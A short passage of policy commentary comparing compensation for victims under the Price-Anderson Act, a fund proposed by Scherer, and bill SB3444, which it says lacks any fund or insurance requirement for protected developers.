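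Victims still need someone to compensate them. The Price-Anderson Act provides about $16 billion for this, and Scherer's fund would help some victims. SB3444 has no fund or insurance requirement, so the victims of a protected developer would have to bear the loss themselves or find someone else to sue.
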